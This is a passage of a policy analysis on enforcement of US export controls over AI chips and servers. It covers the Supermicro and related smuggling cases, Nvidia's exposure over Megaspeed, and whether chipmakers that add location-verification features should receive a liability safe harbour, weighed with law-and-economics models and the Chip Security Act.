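The alleged cover-up is the part of the case most relevant to verification. When Supermicro's compliance staff came to audit the buyer in August 2025, the servers were already gone, and the defendants had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

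A working location feature would have made this much harder. The auditors could have requested replies from the devices whose serial numbers were on their list, and a replica with no working processor can't sign a reply to a server, even if its stickers are convincing. The location reports would also have reached the compliance team without passing through the sales executives who were allegedly deceiving it.

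Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the case. The export conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

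Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two, but it is still under scrutiny. The Securities and Exchange Commission sent it a subpoena in April 2026, the second it has received since 2024, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). A grand jury has also subpoenaed it, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence and does not imply that it broke the law.

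The Cadence settlement suggests that Supermicro could be penalised even if it was deceived. Cadence paid $140.6 million although its sales staff in China had hidden a customer's identity from its compliance team. The alleged organiser at Supermicro was far more senior than those staff. As the exporter, Supermicro could also be held strictly liable if the buyer had intended the servers for China from the start. The maximum penalty for the $510 million of servers alone would be just over $1 billion.

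Nvidia's position is different because it supplied the processors, while Supermicro exported the servers. The Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia of anything when it announced the indictment. Senators Banks and Warren nevertheless asked the commerce secretary to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's own export licences, in a letter released with the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026). Suspension would be a heavier sanction than most fines, and the Commerce Department would not have to prove a violation in court first.

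### Other prosecutions

Most of the other American cases involve small front companies. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that used a sham property company in Tampa. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond and Cham Li among them. Gerut reports that prosecutors say 400 Nvidia A100s reached China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that investigators stopped two further attempts involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

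A company that sells chips may have little to do with their export, as a Texas case shows. The Wire China reports that a businessman named Hsu used a Houston shell company, Hao Global, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo. According to Epoch AI's reading of a plea agreement in the case, 1,776 of the chips are believed to have reached China. Lenovo was not the exporter because the sale took place inside the United States.

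In another case, the sellers' own checks seem to have worked. The Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. English ordered 750 servers, worth $170 million, in October 2023. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Court records include a message in which Zheng tells Kelly to remove every reference to China from a sales pitch.

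Taiwan has gone further and charged someone who worked for a chipmaker. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants allegedly forged papers to make it look as if the servers were running at a site in Taiwan. Seventy-four had gone to China, most through Indonesia, and customs officers stopped the other 56, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) and AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

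The prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and are seeking the maximum sentence of five years. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

The charges in Taiwan are forgery and breach of trust. Breach of trust is ordinarily an offence against an employer or client, so prosecutors there are treating the companies as victims. An American agency considering the same facts might instead ask whether the manager's knowledge counted as Nvidia's.

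### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, raises harder questions for Nvidia than any of the prosecutions. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is the basis for suspecting large-scale diversion. Some of the missing processors may have been in transit or in storage, and the gap doesn't show that any of them reached China.

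The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement the two departments issued on 16 November 2026. Neither department has announced charges against the company or its executives.

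Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had been checking its shipments, but customers often left servers boxed for weeks or months, and Nvidia's inspectors came to feel that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

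His account and the departments' timeline are compatible, but neither gives the date when Megaspeed first blocked an inspection. If Nvidia kept selling for months afterwards, BIS could argue that Nvidia ignored a red flag. If Nvidia stopped within days, it did roughly what the rules require.

Boxed chips are also a problem for location verification, since a processor without power can't answer a server. A customer that has sold its chips could claim for some time that they are still in storage. Verification would have helped with Megaspeed only if Nvidia had set a deadline for the first reply and treated a missed deadline as a warning.

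Megaspeed's ownership may matter as much as the location of its chips. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If investigators found that Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, unlicensed sales to Megaspeed would have violated the headquarters rule even if every processor was still in Malaysia, so a perfect location record would not have protected the seller.

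### Complaints about the Commerce Department

A chipmaker's exposure also depends on whether BIS pursues the cases it could bring. Two years ago, BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, by Grunewald and Fist's count. They added that it was reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew of a violation, though it had the power to. Congress has since given BIS another $44 million, and the administration has asked for enough staff to double its export-control workforce, according to Gerut.

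CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) reported former officials' claims that interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others had frustrated investigators looking into suspicious exports of Nvidia chips. It also reported that dozens of investigations had almost stopped during 2025 and that investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a passage in which one former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." An earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), included similar allegations from former employees.

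In their joint statement of November, Commerce and Justice claimed an "extremely strong track record" and credited the Megaspeed investigation to Commerce's work under Lutnick. They said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties, which is hard to reconcile with the published settlements.

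The number of defendants could rise even if cases have stalled at Commerce, as former officials complain, because federal prosecutors bring criminal charges and can work with the FBI. A stall would show more clearly in civil penalties, which only BIS imposes. BIS has announced none against an AI chip or server company over a customer's resale, but that could equally be because the law gives it little to charge such a company with, or because the cases are still at an early stage. Some of the former officials are unnamed, and no inquiry has yet tested their claims.

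According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What Nvidia could be liable for

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly denied chip smuggling before he acknowledged it. In May 2025 he told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that some of the systems weighed nearly two tons. He repeated the denial that November, on the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests and five months after Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed. At the December 2026 hearing he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

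The admission does not make Nvidia liable for the chips already in China. Huang said that the company had obeyed the export rules, that it had never knowingly diverted anything, and that the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer". If so, most of the diverted chips are several sales removed from Nvidia, and BIS would have to show that Nvidia knew of a violation or helped cause one.

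Megaspeed may not fit that description, because Epoch AI cites reports that it bought directly from Nvidia as well as from Aivres, a server maker. Nvidia would be the exporter in any direct sale abroad, and would be strictly liable if the chips were bound for China when it shipped them. Nobody has published evidence that any were.

The hearing also covered what Huang personally knew about this customer. He acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or to the government. Some reports link her to Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her sensitive information. He told a senator that the relationship had not raised any red flags. Elsewhere in his testimony, he described a customer that seemed unwilling to let Nvidia see all its boxes, which is the more relevant warning sign in export law.

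Now that Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, it has to be careful not to violate General Prohibition Ten by servicing smuggled machines. Nvidia told Gerut that it does not service or support diverted systems, but it can apply that policy only to machines it can identify as diverted.

Senator Warren has also questioned the accuracy of Nvidia's statements to investors. In a letter to Teter and the head of the board's audit committee, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June, she asked what records supported the claims of "no evidence" and whether the committee had reviewed the company's export compliance since the Supermicro indictment. She noted that Nvidia warns in its annual report of fines and criminal sanctions if it breaks the rules. If Nvidia misled investors, securities law would apply, and a safe harbour in the export rules would not cover it.

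The senators' accusations at the hearing went further than any published evidence. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren saying in her opening statement that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" and had perhaps lied to regulators. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. AP reported that Teter's testimony the day before contradicted Huang's. A knowingly false statement to Congress can be a crime even if the underlying sales were lawful, but no court or agency has found that either man made one.

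Chipmakers can also face private lawsuits over resale. Ukrainian citizens are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas over ordinary components found in Russian missiles and drones. The manufacturers have argued that they did not make the sales, and the judge was due to hear their motion to dismiss in May 2026. The suit relies on Texas law, so relief from BIS penalties would not by itself protect the manufacturers from it.

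More penalties may also follow. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years, and the earlier settlements did too. Applied Materials, for example, made the last of its charged shipments through Korea in 2022 and settled in February 2026. At that pace, a civil case over servers that went to China in May 2025 would end around the start of 2029.

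## The case for a safe harbour

Nvidia sent inspectors to check on Megaspeed, and what they noticed made Nvidia suspicious. If BIS ever argued that Nvidia had ignored a red flag, BIS would rely on what those inspectors noticed. A chipmaker that had sent no inspectors might have kept selling to Megaspeed for longer and would have had less to explain to BIS.

If BIS can punish a chipmaker over what its chips report, a chipmaker without a safe harbour has a reason not to look, and the government loses the help of the company best placed to find out where the chips went.

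### Why looking can cost more than it saves

Legal scholars analysed a general version of the problem in the 1990s, for crimes that employees commit at work. An American company is usually liable for such crimes even if it had forbidden them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that a larger fine can make companies police their staff less.

Monitoring changes a company's expected penalties in two ways. It deters some employees from committing crimes, so the company has fewer to answer for. It also makes the government more likely to learn of the remaining crimes, because prosecutors can subpoena the company's records and employees can report what the records show. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. When the liability enhancement effect is larger,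 the company saves money by not monitoring.

In their example, five employees of a firm that doesn't monitor them break the law, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm can then expect to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A bigger fine widens the gap, because it raises the expected fines with and without monitoring in the same proportion.

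In a variant of the example, monitoring saves the firm money. It cuts the number of offenders from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one only to one in three, so the firm expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. But the firm saves only a third of a fine by preventing three crimes, so it will tend to monitor less than the public would want.

Chip diversion differs from this model because the wrongdoers are a chipmaker's customers, or their customers, rather than its employees. A company can dismiss an employee, but its main sanction against a distant buyer is to stop supplying and supporting it. A company is also liable for its employees' crimes whether or not it knew of them, while a chipmaker is generally not liable for a customer's independent resale. This difference in liability can strengthen the incentive not to monitor. In Arlen and Kraakman's model,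 monitoring helps the government discover a liability that already exists. Under General Prohibition Ten, a violation requires knowledge, which a location reading can provide.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips abroad each year and smugglers divert 2% of them, worth $200 million. If the chipmaker is liable for every diverted chip and the penalty is twice the chips' value, it would owe $400 million. The sales figure and diversion rate are invented, but twice the value is the usual statutory maximum.

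If the chips have no verification feature, the chance that BIS will penalise the chipmaker is 1%. The chipmaker's expected liability, meaning the penalty multiplied by that chance, is $4 million a year.

The chipmaker now adds a verification feature. Smugglers find the chips riskier to handle, and diversion halves to $100 million, which reduces the full penalty to $200 million. But the location records raise the chance of a penalty to 25%, so the chipmaker's expected liability rises to $50 million, more than twelve times what it was before the feature was added.

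A safe harbour that removes 90% of that liability leaves $5 million. That is still $1 million more than the chipmaker would expect to pay if it had done nothing, even before the cost of the feature. The chipmaker would need 92% relief to break even on liability. Even complete immunity would leave it only $4 million a year better off than a chipmaker without the feature, or 0.04% of its foreign sales.

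At these odds, a safe harbour removes a reason not to adopt the feature but gives chipmakers hardly any reason to adopt it. The result changes if a chipmaker without the feature has a 10% chance of a penalty.

| Expected liability per year | 1% chance of penalty without verification | 10% chance of penalty without verification |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | $4 million | $40 million |
| Verification, no relief | $50 million | $50 million |
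| Verification, 90% relief | $5 million | $5 million |
| Effect of adopting with relief | $1 million more | $35 million less |

In the second column, an adopter would break even with 20% relief, and 90% relief would cover a feature costing up to $35 million a year. If the chance of a penalty without verification rose above 12.5%, adoption would reduce expected liability even without a safe harbour. Compared with doing nothing, a safe harbour can never save an adopter more than a non-adopter expects to pay.

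The example depends heavily on the assumption that the chipmaker is liable for every diverted chip. Under present law, a chipmaker that sells through American server makers is liable for few of those chips, and its expected liability without verification may be close to zero. The $50 million is probably also too high, because a customer's resale would usually not put a chipmaker in violation if it answered every alert by cutting off the customer and refusing to service the chips.

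The remaining risk comes from alerts that the chipmaker doubts. At an invented price of $25,000 each, $10 billion buys 400,000 chips. If smugglers divert 1% of them and the feature also gives a false alarm for 1% of the rest, the compliance staff will receive nearly 8,000 alerts, about half of them wrong. The chipmaker will probably keep supplying some customers who turn out to be smugglers, and when BIS reviews the file later, it will know which alerts were true. A safe harbour is easiest to defend as protection for a firm that made such judgements honestly.

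### Reducing the penalty for firms that police themselves

The simplest remedy Arlen and Kraakman consider is to keep the company liable but bar the government from using the company's own monitoring records against it. BIS could then use a location record to pursue a smuggler but not the chipmaker. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust such a promise, writing that it "simply strains credulity" to expect a firm to report misconduct in the belief that the authorities will ignore what they have learned. A chipmaker might well doubt that BIS investigators could set aside a record showing a chip's serial number and the city it was in.

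A broader privilege would keep the records out of every proceeding. Arlen and Kraakman object that this would also protect the culprits. For chips, it would defeat the purpose, because the government wants to use the records to find smugglers.

Another remedy is to lower the penalty in proportion to the higher chance of detection, so that the company expects to pay the same amount per offence whether it monitors or not. In the chip example, verification makes a penalty 25 times as likely, so BIS would divide the penalty by 25, a cut of 96%. Because verification also halves diversion, the chipmaker's expected liability would fall from $4 million to $2 million.

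BIS would have to know both probabilities to do this. Epoch AI could only guess, within a wide range, how much diversion anyone detects, and the chance that BIS then penalises a particular chipmaker is even harder to estimate.

This remedy also leaves what Arlen and Kraakman call a credibility problem. Monitoring deters people only if they believe it is happening. Once a brokerage has convinced its staff that it listens to their calls, it can save money by not listening, and the staff can work that out. A chipmaker would face a similar temptation to advertise location verification and ship chips that support it without ever examining their replies, because a smuggler can't see whether it does.

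Arlen and Kraakman's preferred solution for most corporate crime is a "composite" regime, which combines a high default penalty with a lower one for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Because a company must do these things to earn the lower penalty, it has a reason to do them even when everyone already believes that it does. A company that does them still pays a penalty equal to the social harm divided by the chance of detection. Of the four forms of safe harbour, a penalty reduction with firm conditions is closest to this regime. An exemption or a complete defence would go further than Arlen and Kraakman recommend.

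The default penalty matters as much as the discount. Arlen and Kraakman show that this penalty is high enough if it equals the harm divided by the chance of catching a company that does no policing. If each diverted chip does harm equal to its price (another invented figure) and the chance of detection is 1%, the default penalty would be 100 times the price. A smaller penalty can also work, but the usual maximum is twice the price. At a 1% chance of detection, the chipmaker would expect to pay two cents per dollar of diverted chips. BIS can't raise the penalty much further without Congress, so it would have to raise the chance of imposing one.

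The formula also makes generous relief hard to justify. At a 25% chance of detection, it implies that a chipmaker that polices itself should still pay four times the harm. With 90% relief from the statutory maximum, the chipmaker would pay 20% of the chips' price, which is the right amount only if a dollar of diverted chips does five cents of harm. A supporter of the safe harbour could answer that the government can't charge the ideal penalty anyway, and that it gains more from getting chipmakers to look for diversion than from charging them the right amount afterwards. That answer is reasonable if verification halves diversion, but much weaker if smugglers can easily evade verification.

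### Whether credit for self-disclosure is enough

One objection is that BIS already reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) provides a way to test whether these reductions are large enough to encourage disclosure. In its model, a violator reports itself only if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The discount therefore has to be at least 99% if that chance is 1%, and at least 75% if it is 25%.

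Kaplow and Shavell argued for lower penalties for violators who report themselves. If the penalty for reporting equals the average penalty violators would expect if they stayed silent, the law deters them just as well, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who come forward. Violators who dislike risk would accept a somewhat smaller discount in exchange for a certain penalty.

Two recent settlements give very different results on this test. Bosch disclosed its violations and paid half the value of its sales, which is a quarter of the maximum. A company that expected the same treatment would disclose only if it thought its chance of getting caught was 25% or more. GlobalFoundries paid about 1.5% of the maximum, and on those terms disclosure makes sense even when detection is very unlikely. BIS also closes many disclosed cases without a fine. The existing credit may well be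 enough to persuade a company that discovers an honest mistake to disclose it.

Kaplow and Shavell's violators know what they have done, but a chipmaker without a verification feature usually doesn't, and it has to decide whether to build one before it knows what the feature would reveal. Suppose the chipmaker in the example installs the feature, finds all $100 million of diverted chips and discloses everything. It would pay $50 million at Bosch's rate or about $3 million at GlobalFoundries'. Without the feature, it would have expected to pay $4 million. Disclosure credit therefore makes the feature worth installing only if the chipmaker can count on treatment close to GlobalFoundries', and BIS doesn't promise that.

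Some of the rules on disclosure also discourage chipmakers from looking for violations. BIS treats deliberate silence about a significant violation as an aggravating factor, so a chipmaker that finds one risks a heavier penalty if it doesn't report it. If a chip sent its location straight to BIS, the chipmaker might also be too late to claim credit for disclosure. Most often, a chipmaker would discover someone else's violation. Under a policy that BIS announced in April 2023, a tip about another company can earn credit if it leads to enforcement action, but the chipmaker benefits only if BIS later brings a case against the chipmaker itself.

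For comparison, the federal guidelines for sentencing companies, in force since 1991, reduce criminal fines for companies that have effective compliance programmes, report themselves or cooperate. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argued that the reductions were too small to make up for the greater chance of punishment that these steps bring. The percentage reductions were smallest for large companies whose managers had taken part in the crime, even though these are the cases in which prosecutors most need a company's help.

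As evidence, Arlen cited a finding that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before. If the guidelines had led companies to detect and report more crimes, the crimes would probably have ended sooner. The finding is suggestive, but other factors could have kept the duration the same.

Arlen thought the Justice Department's own policy gave companies a much stronger incentive. Since 1999 it has encouraged prosecutors to consider not prosecuting companies that police themselves and cooperate. In March 2026 the department extended its presumption against prosecution to export cases, so a chipmaker that discloses a violation is now less likely to be prosecuted. It can still face a civil penalty. BIS is not bound by the sentencing guidelines and can close a case with a warning letter, so Arlen's criticism applies to it only by analogy. The question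 in both settings is whether a company that looks for violations and reports them can expect to pay less than one that does neither.

### Who has proposed it

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to limit chipmakers' liability for diversion in return for verification features. The argument therefore has to draw on work that isn't about export controls. Arlen explained why liability can discourage monitoring, Arlen and Kraakman designed a penalty that depends on a company's own policing, and Kaplow and Shavell worked out how large a discount for reporting must be.

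Grunewald and Fist come closest to applying the diagnosis to chips. They argue that ECRA encourages companies to do only enough diligence to avoid legal exposure. Chip companies therefore often don't know where their products end up, even though they have large budgets and a central place in the supply chain. But none of their six recommendations would limit liability. They want chipmakers to add software-based location verification, and suggest that BIS encourage it through licensing, by requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

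The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips and oblige companies to tell BIS when they have credible information that a chip is somewhere its licence does not allow. As introduced, the bill did not protect companies from liability for what they reported, so a chipmaker would have to collect evidence and hand it over even if doing so increased its own liability.

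Other proposals would make penalties more likely for companies that don't look for signs of diversion. Grunewald and Fist cite a December 2024 report in which the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags properly. Grunewald and Fist also recommend paying whistleblowers and letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty. Their model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which they say has helped the agency collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

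Rewards for whistleblowers would also increase the risk for chipmakers that verify, because employees who can read location records have more to report. Without a safe harbour, such rewards could make chipmakers even more reluctant to create the records. The rewards would also make a safe harbour more valuable, because a chipmaker that had declined to verify would lack its protection if its own staff reported it.

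## The case for keeping liability whole

Nobody appears to have proposed a liability safe harbour for verifiable chips, so nobody has published a rebuttal of one. But members of Congress have taken two positions that count against the idea, and Senator Elizabeth Warren holds both. The first is that a chipmaker must investigate its customers whatever technology it puts in its chips. The second is that the government should require the technology by law, in which case it would not need to offer chipmakers lighter penalties for adopting it.

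### The senators' argument about diligence

Four days after the Justice Department announced the Supermicro charges, Warren and Jim Banks wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's duties to check its customers "cannot be waived or outsourced". In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, they argued that a company that could not detect diversion by its customers in Southeast Asia was very unlikely to control what happened to chips it sold directly to China. They thought BIS could no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome.

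They asked BIS to pause and review Nvidia's licences for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and not to reauthorise any until it had independently checked the end users in person. They also asked that future licences for Southeast Asian intermediaries include end-user commitments open to independent audit, and that BIS automatically revoke a licence if it verified a breach.

Automatic revocation is nearly the opposite of a safe harbour. Nvidia would lose a licence over a customer's breach even if it had discovered and reported the breach itself, so it would have a strong reason not to look for breaches. The senators could reply that independent auditors would look for them, but that would require enough auditors, and BIS has had only a handful of officers in the region.

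In her June letter to Nvidia, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren treats monitoring after a sale as part of a company's diligence. She asked the board's audit committee about "customer diligence, and post-sale product monitoring" and any use of outside auditors. She also noted that Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner.

The concern is bipartisan. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, asked at the December hearing whether the country could entrust such technology to companies "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The senators question whether Nvidia had investigated enough for its beliefs about customers to be worth much.

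There is good evidence that customer checks do things a location feature can't. They can stop a sale before anything ships, as one seller's controls did with the $170 million order in the Zheng case. A location feature would have reported on those servers only after they had shipped. Checks can also reveal who owns a customer, which matters when a Chinese company may be using chips that never leave Malaysia.

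But checks also fail. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared replica servers for the company's auditors, a deception that location reports would probably have exposed. Checks and location reports detect different kinds of diversion, so a chipmaker that gave up one for the other would miss some of it.

### What a protected chipmaker might stop doing

A safe harbour could lead a company to make that exchange. The invented chipmaker has $10 billion of foreign sales. Once it has a verification feature, smugglers divert $100 million of its chips a year and its expected liability is $50 million. Suppose it also spends $20 million a year investigating its customers, and that diversion would double to $200 million if it stopped.

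Without a safe harbour, a chipmaker that spends $20 million on investigations would raise its expected liability from $50 million to $100 million by stopping them, so it keeps investigating. If a safe harbour cut its liability by 90%, stopping would raise expected liability only from $5 million to $10 million. The chipmaker would probably stop, since it would save $20 million and lose $5 million, and smugglers would then divert as many chips as they had before the verification feature existed.

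Real chipmakers have other reasons to check their customers. The November 2026 data-centre rule requires them to look into ownership, and a smuggling scandal can damage a company far more than the fine. Still, the example shows that relief from liability can cancel out the benefit of the verification feature a chipmaker adopted to qualify for it.

The example also assumes that the feature alone earns the chipmaker its relief. If the chipmaker also had to keep up its customer checks, it would lose the relief by stopping them, and its expected liability would return to $100 million. Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime works this way. BIS would have to judge whether the checks were good enough, but it already judges compliance programmes in this way when it sets penalties. The senators' argument is therefore strong against an unconditional safe harbour but much weaker against one that requires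 diligence.

### Paying people to report diversion

Congress could also keep penalties at their current size and make them more likely to be imposed. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would have BIS reward people who report violations of the chip controls. Grunewald and Fist recommend the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. In larger cases, the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects. At those rates, an informant could receive $8 million to $24 million from the maximum penalty of $80 million on the $40 million Malaysian order, which might persuade a warehouse manager or a broker's assistant to report a violation.

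In principle, rewards for informants could make verification worthwhile without a safe harbour. In the example, adopting the feature pays once a non-adopter's chance of a penalty exceeds 12.5%. Informants would have to raise that chance from 1%, which is a lot to expect. They would also make penalties more likely for companies that verify, since staff there can report what the location records show. If a verifying company's chance of a penalty rose from 25% to 40%, a non-adopter's chance would have to exceed 20% before adoption paid.

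An informant who proves that chips are in Shenzhen hasn't shown that the chipmaker is liable, because liability usually depends on what the chipmaker knew. Rewards for informants would therefore work best at exposing companies whose own employees are involved, as Cadence's were. If the rewards come out of the penalties BIS collects, they will also draw informants towards companies that can pay, because a person who reports a shell company with no money may get nothing.

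Neither of these is a reason to reject the rewards, which would help BIS find smugglers and would be hard for smugglers to guard against. But the rewards would do little to change a chipmaker's decision about verification while the chipmaker has so little liability for its customers' resales.

### Requiring the feature by law

The Chip Security Act would directly change a chipmaker's decision whether to adopt verification features. Warren supports it, arguing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If the law forbids a company to export untagged chips, the company doesn't need a reward for tagging them.

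Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would add a revised text of the bill to the House's annual defence bill. The revised text covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and the computers that contain them. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every such product that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it to China or another destination of concern.

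Commerce would have to report to Congress on the available mechanisms within 210 days after enactment and propose regulations within 270. If the president signed the measure on 31 December 2026, the report would be due by 29 July 2027, the proposed rule by 27 September and the final rule by the end of 2027.

The requirement extends only as far as the recommendations in Commerce's own report, and only to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a firmer version in March that would have applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Under the June text, Commerce could require stronger mechanisms after a further assessment, but the first of these mechanisms might not take effect until the end of 2030. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other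 conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### How the bill would change liability

Under the amendment, any breach of the requirement counts as a violation of ECRA. Suppose the California server maker sends its $40 million order to Malaysia without an approved mechanism. BIS could fine it up to $80 million, even if the buyer is honest and the servers never leave the building. BIS would not have to trace any chips, and unless the regulations said otherwise, it probably wouldn't have to prove what the server maker knew.

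A mandate gives companies a far stronger incentive than a safe harbour could. In the example where a non-adopter has a 1% chance of a penalty, complete immunity saves the chipmaker at most $4 million a year. If it exported $10 billion of chips in breach of the mandate, it could face a penalty of up to $20 billion, and BIS could discover the breach by examining the product. A large company is unlikely to run that risk to avoid installing a software feature.

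The amendment does not settle who would be liable. It attaches the requirement to the product and requires Commerce to seek comments on which "categories of persons" should be subject to it. The requirement excludes foundries, unless they also design the chips, and chips inside the United States. A chipmaker that sells only to the California server maker might therefore have no legal duty of its own, but it would still have to supply the feature because the server maker couldn't export without it.

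The 2025 version required companies to report diversion, but the June text says only that Commerce "may include" a reporting duty in its final rule. If it does, a company would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to rule out that a chip had gone to a destination of concern, once the company had had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It would also have to report signs of tampering.

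That trigger is broad enough to cover the problem that Nvidia's inspectors met at Megaspeed. A chip left in its box can't respond to a location check, so after some period the chipmaker would have to report it, along with any chips that respond from the wrong country. The rule would need to set that period, or a customer could delay a report indefinitely by promising to unpack its servers. A chipmaker that keeps quiet about a customer's diversion is generally acting lawfully today, but under such a rule its silence could itself be a violation.

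A company would get no protection in return for reporting. The amendment does not direct Commerce to "limit any other enforcement authority", so the existing prohibitions would continue alongside the new requirement. An exporter whose chips all had working mechanisms would still be strictly liable for shipping them to a forbidden destination. A chipmaker that kept servicing a chip after reporting it as diverted would still violate General Prohibition Ten. And because reports would be compulsory, BIS might not give them the credit it gives to voluntary self-disclosures.

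However, the clause on enforcement powers only prevents anyone from reading the measure as an order to Commerce to go easier on companies, but does not forbid Commerce to do so. The amendment also directs Commerce to "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms. It does not define "incentives", so BIS could reasonably count a penalty reduction as one.

The only reward the amendment itself describes concerns licensing. Commerce's report must include any recommendations for more flexible rules on where companies may send chips that have a mechanism. If Commerce acted on them, the result would resemble the exemption, one of the four forms of safe harbour, because an exporter that no longer needs a licence for Malaysia can't be liable for lacking one. The chipmaker's liability if a chip later turned up in China would stay the same.

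Commerce would also gain the power to verify the location and ownership of exported chips itself, keep a record of where each one is and who is using it, and require designers, manufacturers and sellers to supply the data. This weakens the argument for a safe harbour, because BIS has less need to reward chipmakers for cooperating if it can demand the data. BIS would still depend on chipmakers to decide how hard to investigate an ambiguous reading, and a company that fears liability might just forward the data and wait for instructions.

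### The bill's status on 5 December 2026

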